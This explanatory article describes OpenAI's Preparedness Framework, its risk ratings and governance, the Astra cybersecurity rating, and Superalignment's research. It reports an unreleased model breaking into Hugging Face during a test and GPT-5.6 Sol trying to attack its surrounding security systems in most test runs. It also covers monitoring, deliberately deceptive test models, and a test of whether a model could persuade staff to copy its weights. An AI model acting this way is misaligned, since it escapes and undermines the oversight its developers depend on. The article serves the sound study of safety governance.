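OpenAI's argument is a good reason to keep a safety team close to products, but it doesn't settle who should decide when a model is ready. Users found the flattery only after OpenAI had released the model. A team can study real conversations every day and also have the right to hold back the next release, but OpenAI gave Safety Systems only the job of studying conversations.

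## Preparedness and the measurement of catastrophic risk

Safety Systems worked on how models answered users, while Preparedness had to find out how much damage someone could do with a model, ideally before anyone outside OpenAI had access to it. DIGIT reported that Aleksander Madry had worked full-time at OpenAI for about six months when the company announced the team. His early hires included Tejal Patwardhan, Kevin Liu and Todor Markov. A recruiting notice, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, predicted that the team would be among OpenAI's most important for reducing the risk from AGI.

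Madry wanted national security experts and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. He was looking for people who would ask themselves, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" The team had also begun talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees nuclear technology in the United States. OpenAI announced no budget for Preparedness.

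### From a worry to a rating

Under the 2023 framework, Preparedness first assigns each risk to a category. For example, the risk that a model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers belongs to cybersecurity. Each category has four levels, from "low", where the danger is not yet significant, to "critical", the maximum level of concern. OpenAI defined the levels by what a model can do, so that testers could compare the definitions with test results.

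The testers then look for the worst the model can do, using tailored prompts and specially trained versions of the model. A chatbot may give an ordinary user no useful help because it is refusing or because the user asked badly, so that result proves little about what the model can do. OpenAI called its target the "worst known case", so the tests may miss a worse case that an attacker knows about.

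These tests produce the pre-mitigation rating, which determines how closely OpenAI must guard the model, since a thief who copied it could get around the safeguards. OpenAI repeats the tests with safeguards in place to produce the post-mitigation rating, which determines whether it may release the model. A "high" rating in a single category, such as cybersecurity, is enough to trigger the restrictions, because abilities in different fields don't improve at the same speed.

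Models gain abilities as training goes on, so OpenAI promised to test before, during and after it. It would also test again after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute usually means raw compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training. If a developer uses 1.5 times as much compute and better methods make each unit 1.5 times as productive, effective compute rises by a factor of

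$$1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$$

and the testers start again. Mowshowitz praised this rule, because Anthropic had promised to test only at every fourfold increase. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI would test about four times and Anthropic twice.

Some safeguards, particularly better security, take a long time to put in place, so the team also had to forecast when models would reach the next level. It planned to study how dangerous abilities grow as models get bigger and to watch for real misuse. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, the team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. It recalculates the trend and finds that a model still in training will be "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts development of that model until it has adequate safeguards.

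The forecasts matter because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a company that stops only when its model becomes critical already has a critical model. OpenAI's rule applied to forecast levels as well as measured ones, which answers the objection if the forecasts come early enough.

Much of this was still a plan. The framework's sample scorecard lists tests for each category but has "X%" where the results would go. Mowshowitz mentioned a biologist who had dismissed the proposed biological tests as nonsense, but he thought the criticism too harsh because OpenAI did not yet intend anyone to run the tests from the document. Madry told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, that his team had spent a couple of months working out the details, and that the guidelines formalised many things OpenAI already did.

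### Cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion

OpenAI wanted the smallest set of categories that would give warning of any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Of the four it chose, one was model autonomy and the other three mainly concerned what people could do with a model's help.

| 2023 category | "Medium" | "High" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
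| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats** | Gives experts meaningfully better help towards a known threat | Gives such help to anyone with basic training, or enables an expert to develop a new threat |
| **Persuasion** | Persuades about as well as typical human writing or conversation | Persuades as well as someone able to change opinion across a country |

The line between "medium" and "high" mattered most in practice because OpenAI could not release a model that remained above "medium" after safeguards. For cyberattacks and weapons, the line depended largely on how much skill the human still needed. A "medium" model could speed up a professional attacker, whereas a "high" one could do much of the professional's work. OpenAI considered help for weapons experts a limited danger because they already know a great deal. If a model could help people who had taken one introductory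 biology course, far more people could pose the same threat.

The concern about persuasion was that a model could produce anything up to its own level with almost no effort, while strong persuasion by people is rare and takes a lot of work. Poor articles are already everywhere, so a model that writes more of them changes little, but one as effective as a national campaigner could change an election. The proposed tests included whether a model's political articles shifted opinion more than articles written by people, and whether it could talk OpenAI staff into copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

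Critics wanted lower thresholds, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that OpenAI would adopt them in the final version. Mowshowitz argued that "high" and "critical" were too close together, because a model that could help an expert develop a new biological threat could probably help with a highly dangerous one too. If so, OpenAI might have very little time between the two levels.

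He also found the persuasion levels "far too vague" and wanted OpenAI to specify how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under what conditions. This criticism is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on how dangerous one thinks the models are. Two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model persuades like a "country-wide change agent".

### Risks missing from the list

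OpenAI assumed its list was incomplete and made Preparedness responsible for finding "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet thought to track. Madry called the guiding principle "paranoia". The team was to follow new research and observed misuse, and argue for a new category when it found enough evidence.

The contest for new ways to misuse OpenAI's models was part of this search. It drew hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages, which OpenAI judged on technical rigour, originality, potential damage and clarity. The winning ideas included using AI to set off a financial crisis, interfere with patients' medication doses and pick targets for blackmail. Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion, which was already on the list. No winning idea became its own category when OpenAI revised the list in 2025.

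Mowshowitz expected unknown unknowns to be the most important risks. He suggested adding a category for a model's general intelligence and economic value, because a very useful model creates pressure to hand decisions over to it, a risk that tests for specific kinds of attack would not detect.

### The study of GPT-4 and biological threats

On 31 January 2024, six weeks after the framework, the team published an attempt to measure one of these risks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether people find and use dangerous biological information better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone.

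The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, they randomly gave half the participants access to the internet and the other half access to both the internet and GPT-4. All participants completed five written research tasks from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, which together covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while those in the other group used the ordinary version.

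Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. They judged accuracy by whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness by whether it included the necessary detail. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. GPT-4 did not make the answers more original or save time.

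None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the researchers made so many comparisons. When researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants give 50 comparisons, so a conventional threshold of 5% would become

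$$\frac{0.05}{50} = 0.001$$

With about 25 people in each group, only a very large effect could meet that standard. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested nothing else.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift," which was too small to be conclusive. It did not treat the lack of statistical significance as proof of safety. Standard significance tests guard mainly against false alarms, and a company looking for early signs of a catastrophe should worry more about missing a real danger.

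A larger study would have settled whether the effect was real, but nobody knew how large an effect would be dangerous. The researchers tried using an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The framework rates a model "medium" if the model gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance", but doesn't specify whether an improvement of 0.88 points is meaningful.

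The study may have understated what GPT-4 could do. Participants had at most five hours, the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and some people given the model never used it. The students also spent time trying to get around its refusals. The experts had a version that refused less often, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more.

Other features of the study may have made GPT-4 look more dangerous than it was. Language models write at length, so answers written with their help could score better for completeness even if the participant had learned nothing more. The tasks also tested only written answers. The researchers found that dangerous information was easier to get online than they had expected. Since biological attacks are still rare, they concluded that laboratory access and practical skill were probably greater obstacles than getting information.

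Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that even "at most a mild uplift" might be too strong a conclusion. He made a similar objection to a study by the research organisation RAND, which had tested only whether language models helped people plan a biological attack but concluded that the models do not increase the risk of one. The RAND study used small groups instead of individuals. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample and its unrestricted version of GPT-4 might explain why it had found some uplift and RAND had found none.

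### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI reduced the four levels to two on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical one also needs them during development.

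OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in the team's work. That makes sense for release decisions, since the old rules treated the two levels alike. But in 2023 OpenAI had defended a graded scale as a way to "get in front of escalating threats". The shorter scale gives outsiders less warning, because a harmless model and one just short of High now have the same status.

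The new rules also replaced the post-mitigation score with two written reports. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report explains how the safeguards reduce the risk and what risk remains. These reports are more informative than a one-word score but harder to compare across models.

OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with its more frequent model releases. It runs automated tests first, with preset scores that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, check the results where necessary. In the 2024 study, OpenAI argued that fully understanding access to dangerous information requires human participants, but it also found such trials expensive. The revised rules on when to test no longer mention a doubling of compute. They cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans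 to release, major new internal agents and, if forecasts justify it, a model partway through development.

OpenAI set five criteria for the list of categories. A risk had to be plausible, measurable and severe. OpenAI defined severe as causing death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also had to be "net new", meaning impossible with the tools of 2021, and its harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats stayed on the list, while AI self-improvement replaced the broader autonomy category.

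OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of Research Categories, for dangers that it wants to study but cannot yet track properly. Much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully test a model's knowledge of it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Its rules for model behaviour would continue to prohibit political manipulation. It would also restrict the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigate covert influence operations.

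There is a good case for this. The persuasion levels were the vaguest in the 2023 framework, and a propaganda campaign rarely kills thousands of people or does all its damage at once. Company rules and investigations probably do more to limit ordinary propaganda than a rating would.

The case is weaker for the most persuasive models. In 2023 OpenAI described persuasion at the critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Mowshowitz thought that no interaction with such a model would be safe, and that its developer should probably delete it. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers do, but it does not limit how persuasive a model may become before OpenAI holds it back. If the difficulty was measurement, OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear threats. It promised to keep studying persuasion, but the framework now covers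 it only as part of other risks, such as the social engineering an autonomous model might use in a cyberattack.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI now rates a model High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" with basic technical training in creating a known threat. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model might look harmless compared with the chatbots people already had.

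In April 2025 OpenAI said that none of its models, even without safeguards, could yet pose severe biological risks. That July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in this category. It described that decision as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) records that by late 2026 the company was using one set of biological tests for High and another for Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, describes tests that include solving laboratory problems, answering virology questions and predicting how proteins will function. The safeguards include "trust-based access", which limits a model to users OpenAI has reason to trust.

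Outside testers check some of this work. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable but not a distinct step beyond its predecessors. One early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio had less than three weeks from first access to final report.

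The first Critical rating came in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported only preliminary evidence of this.

The tests therefore detected the danger before release, but OpenAI had not yet updated its rules to deal with it. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. It said the existing document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then, another unreleased model had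 broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

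## Who could stop a release

Preparedness could rate a model as dangerous but could not block its release. Before the December 2023 framework, OpenAI relied on a review panel it shared with Microsoft, and most of what the public knows about that panel comes from people who say it was bypassed.

### The panel shared with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint effort by OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor that also built products on OpenAI's models. It was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the Times that such safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down.

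Kokotajlo gave the example of a new version of the Bing search engine that Microsoft quietly began testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo said colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

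Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft later acknowledged that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, pointed out this reversal in a letter to Sam Altman.

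Kokotajlo heard the story second-hand, so Microsoft's reversal is the best evidence for it. His word is still the only evidence for his claim that the board did nothing once it knew.

In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, according to the New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow, whose account appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Gizmodo, summarising the same investigation, identified the model as GPT-4. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed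 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Zilis was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account should be read with some caution. The account of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is harder to discount. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The New Yorker had already reported that Murati checked with the general counsel, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

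Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath and also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended in court that Altman released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, did not vouch for Molo's account but said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right that a good outcome would be no excuse, because nobody could have known the outcome before a review.

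None of these accounts describes the company releasing a model that the panel had rejected. Either Microsoft did not ask for the panel's approval, or Altman reportedly misdescribed what the reviewers had approved or needed to see. A stronger veto would not have fixed this, because the panel could only veto models that were submitted to it.

### The December 2023 procedure

OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework a month after the board fired Altman and took him back. Its procedure for decisions had four steps.

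1. Preparedness reports its ratings and forecasts every month to the Safety Advisory Group. If a danger emerges suddenly, it can ask for a faster review.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. It sends the reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quoted.
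3. The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides.
4. The board may reverse the decision.

Sending reports straight to the board dealt with part of the problem Toner had found, because directors would no longer have to rely on the chief executive's account of what the reviewers had said, or think to ask for the documents.

OpenAI also set two limits based on a model's rating after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. OpenAI could therefore keep working on a model with "critical" abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to "high". Some news coverage left out this condition. The Decoder, for example, wrote that models rated "critical" "cannot be developed".

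The Safety Advisory Group is not independent of the chief executive, whom it advises. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* noted that the chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms. The leadership also chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group, and the leadership can make decisions without the group. In the 2025 version of the rules, OpenAI stated that the advisers cannot "filibuster".

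If a model starts doing something dangerous, the rule sensibly lets the chief executive shut it down without waiting for a committee to meet. But it gives him the same freedom to release a model. OpenAI could have required the group's agreement only for releases, and it chose not to.

Some early reports made the procedure sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) gave the team a blocking power in its headline, but the article described a power held by the board.

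### A model rated "high"

Preparedness could not change a model's launch date. If it found, shortly before a planned launch, that a new model could break into well-defended computer systems without human help, it would propose a cybersecurity rating of "high". It could also ask for an urgent review and tell everyone involved that the model needed better safeguards and better protection against theft.

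Safety Systems then trains the model to refuse requests for attacks and adds filters. Preparedness retests the model, still gets working attacks from it, and leaves the rating at "high". Under OpenAI's rules, the researchers may keep developing the model, but nobody may release it.

The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can recommend postponing the launch or adding safeguards, but it cannot stop the launch or order one. It can also disagree with Preparedness and argue that the safeguards have brought the risk down to "medium".

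Altman can stop a launch by withholding his approval. Releasing a model rated "high" would break OpenAI's published rule, but he could stay within the rule by accepting an argument that the model is "medium". The 2023 levels were loosely worded, so someone could often make that argument. A company under pressure to launch would therefore be more likely to dispute the rating than to break the rule.

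If Altman approves the launch, only the board can overrule him. To do so, it has to learn of the decision in time, understand the evidence and be willing to oppose a chief executive whom the previous directors had tried and failed to remove. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that she had worried about the board because its new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice.

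Reversing a release decision after the model is out can still help if the model runs only on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can switch it off. A reversal would be useless for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after adopting these rules. Fortune's sources said staff had nine days to test its safety, while other accounts said about a week. "We basically failed at the process," said one insider quoted by Futurism.

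OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories, so the model was within the limit for release. But the 2023 rules set no minimum time for testing, so a rating that staff had rushed out in nine days counted as much as one based on three months of work. The rules also did not require OpenAI to wait for the results before setting a launch date.

Testing time matters because Preparedness was supposed to search for the worst a model could do, and a longer search finds more. Nine days is very short compared with the six months or more of safety work on GPT-4, though those months included training as well as tests.

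The hurried testing of GPT-4o shows that someone who controls the launch date can weaken the review without overruling anyone. It does not show that the testers missed a dangerous ability. In the hypothetical case above, Preparedness had three weeks and found the problem. With one week it might have found nothing, and OpenAI would have released the model with a clean rating and no objection from the advisory group or the board.

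### The board's safety committee

The board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the GPT-4o launch. According to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, OpenAI announced the committee along with the news that it was training a successor to GPT-4, and said the committee would advise the board on the risks of powerful AI.

The committee's first members were board chairman Bret Taylor, directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Several staff members also took part, including Aleksander Madry of Preparedness and Lilian Weng of Safety Systems. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Altman therefore helped oversee a process in which he made the final decisions.

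OpenAI changed the committee's membership in September 2024. Altman and Taylor left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board the month before, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined them. OpenAI called the new committee independent, meaning that no member worked for the company, though all still sat on the board with Altman. Kolter's research includes making AI models robust against attack, which partly answers Campbell's worry about expertise.

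The committee could now delay a release. Directors can order a delay more easily than a reversal, because they only have to say that a question is still open, not conclude that the chief executive was wrong.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had used its power to hold back releases, according to The New Guard's newsletter *Closing Arguments*. If the report is correct, people other than the chief executive have held back OpenAI releases at least once. Kolter did not name the models, and without knowing which they were or how long they were delayed, outsiders cannot tell how significant the delays were.

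The committee gained a firmer footing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have challenged the change. They agreed not to oppose it on certain terms, several of which concerned safety:

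- The committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the release would otherwise be permissible.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend that board's meetings as an observer and receives the safety information its directors receive.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

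OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would find it harder to take this power away quietly because it promised two state attorneys general that the committee would have it.

The committee still depends on OpenAI's staff for most of what it knows. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from the board in November 2023, testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep directors informed, and that she and others had come to doubt what Altman told them. Under the 2025 rules, the committee can demand reports, but it must know enough to identify which ones it needs.

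### What changed in April 2025

Under the 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group still recommends, the chief executive or a delegate still decides, and the board can still reverse the decision. But OpenAI dropped the rule that a model could be released only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. A model with a High capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

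The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are adequate. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose changes such as a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The leadership then makes the final decision, which explicitly includes "accepting any residual risks".

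The chief executive could release the hypothetical model that can break into well-defended systems if he concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, even against his advisers' judgment. He would no longer need to argue that the model is really "medium".

OpenAI had produced the score by running the same capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It dropped the score because of problems with this approach, which it now called "flawed". A model that refuses every question in a test gets a reassuring score, but that is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get out of it. Studying each safeguard separately is better science, though it leaves outsiders without a simple threshold that they could see OpenAI cross.

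A new clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements further if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

Other changes made it harder to bypass the review. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group now decides. Under that rule, Murati would have known in 2023 whom to ask about the new model, and a remark about what the lawyers had said would not have settled the question. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and report suspected violations. Staff could now more easily catch a false claim that the reviewers had approved a model, unless the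 leadership had used its right to decide without the group.

### Astra

Astra was the first model to fall under the rules for Critical, the most dangerous level. In one expert-led test, according to OpenAI, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model two days after announcing the Critical rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

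| | 2023 rules | 2025 rules | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical in cybersecurity** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Rated it Critical, citing attacks on a browser and an operating system |
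| **Further development** | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to "high" | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks and larger runs for longer, and continued smaller-scale work |
| **Release** | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to "medium" | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Released it with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

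Astra might not have been rated "critical" under the 2023 rules. Breaking a browser and an operating system is far less than breaking all software, and OpenAI's published examples do not clearly show Astra planning a new kind of attack from a general goal. The examples fit the 2023 description of "high" well. With that rating, the 2023 rules would have allowed OpenAI to continue development but required a score of "medium" before release. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI recognised the danger earlier and then relied more on judgement.

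Whether OpenAI followed the 2025 rule on development depends on what counts as a halt. It paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new security requirements, and restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating. OpenAI could say that it stopped the most dangerous work, decided what protections that work needed, and resumed once they were in place. But the rule was to "halt further development", with no exception for smaller experiments.

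It is also hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the rule. OpenAI says it stopped training for two weeks to secure its training systems after another of its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might be Critical. The two events came so close together that the rating may have prolonged a stoppage the break-in had started. A company without such an incident might have found it harder to stop.

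The delay had drawbacks. OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token, the small pieces of text a model produces, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin put the extra compute at roughly 20%. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the developer interface stops (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

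OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on the model's behaviour. It designed a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and set up monitors to stop the model if it acted without authorisation. These measures cover both dangers OpenAI had identified, a malicious user and a model acting on its own.

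OpenAI did not say in its account of the decision what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, or whether Kolter's committee had reviewed or delayed the release. Outsiders could therefore tell that Astra was late, but not whether anyone had delayed it by overruling someone else.

Two weeks after saying it was rewriting the framework, OpenAI still rated Astra against the April 2025 thresholds, which it repeated almost word for word, and mentioned no replacement. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the rewrite. The April 2025 document details safeguards only for High models, so OpenAI was working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while deciding whether its first one was ready.

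## Superalignment's research programme

Superalignment worked on how people could control AI systems that did not yet exist, so it had no release to approve or hold back. OpenAI gave it four years, until mid-2027, to solve "the core technical challenges" of the problem. OpenAI would count the work as a success only if the evidence convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. Jan Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

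The team kept the 2022 plan's idea of having AI do most of the research. It would first build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use a lot of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year for it to work on superintelligence. The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike doubted that it would pass 100 before the deadline, because he expected "millions of virtual people" to do most of the work.

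### An AI that does alignment research

Leike planned to automate the job one kind of task at a time, with people moving to whatever remained. The gains become very large only when almost nothing remains, because the human part of the work sets the pace:

$$\text{greatest possible speed-up} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the work left to people}}$$

Leike was aiming for 99% or 99.9% automation. If people still do 10% of the work, output can rise tenfold at most, whereas it can rise a thousandfold if they do only 0.1%.

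Some alignment research tasks are ordinary engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. Leike expected the AI industry to automate those whatever his team did. Superalignment would concentrate on judgements specific to alignment, such as which experiment might improve human oversight, or what to try after finishing a paper. These are harder to automate because experts disagree about the answers. The team had already tried GPT-4 as an alignment researcher and found it wasn't smart enough to be much use.

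### The three parts of the plan

The first part was a training signal that would still work once people could no longer judge a model's answers unaided. One approach, scalable oversight, continued the 2022 work on having AI help people judge AI, for instance by criticising a model's answers. The other, generalisation, was to study whether a model trained on tasks people can judge would also behave well on tasks they can't, because people will never check most of what an advanced system does.

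Filan worried that scalable oversight might produce criticisms that merely sound good to people. Leike thought the team could measure how often that happened. In one test, researchers plant flaws in good answers, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed answers from the originals, and ask another copy to write criticisms. If the first copy identified 90% of the flawed answers but the second copy's criticisms mentioned the flaw in only 60%, the 30-point difference would mean that the model can detect many flaws that its criticisms leave out.

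The second part was to check the finished model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Leike wanted to keep these checks separate from training so that they would give independent evidence, since a model trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without becoming safer.

The third part was to test the whole method on deliberately misaligned models. The team would train a model to lie consistently for a harmless purpose, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see whether the checks caught it. Leike compared this to hiring someone to get past a building's security and shake your hand. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers because the model might succeed.

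### A weak supervisor for a strong model

In December 2023, the team published its main experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Nobody could yet test whether people can supervise a superhuman model, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
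2. Train the large model, the "student", on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it can do. This is the "strong ceiling".

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then

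$$\text{PGR} = \frac{72 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.6$$

The PGR is 0 if the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues hoped for a result well above 0 because a large model has already learned a great deal before this training starts. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also tell whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor then has to bring out an existing ability, which is easier than teaching a new one. The result could still be near 0, because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

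All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The smallest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| **22 language tasks**, such as judging ethics or sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
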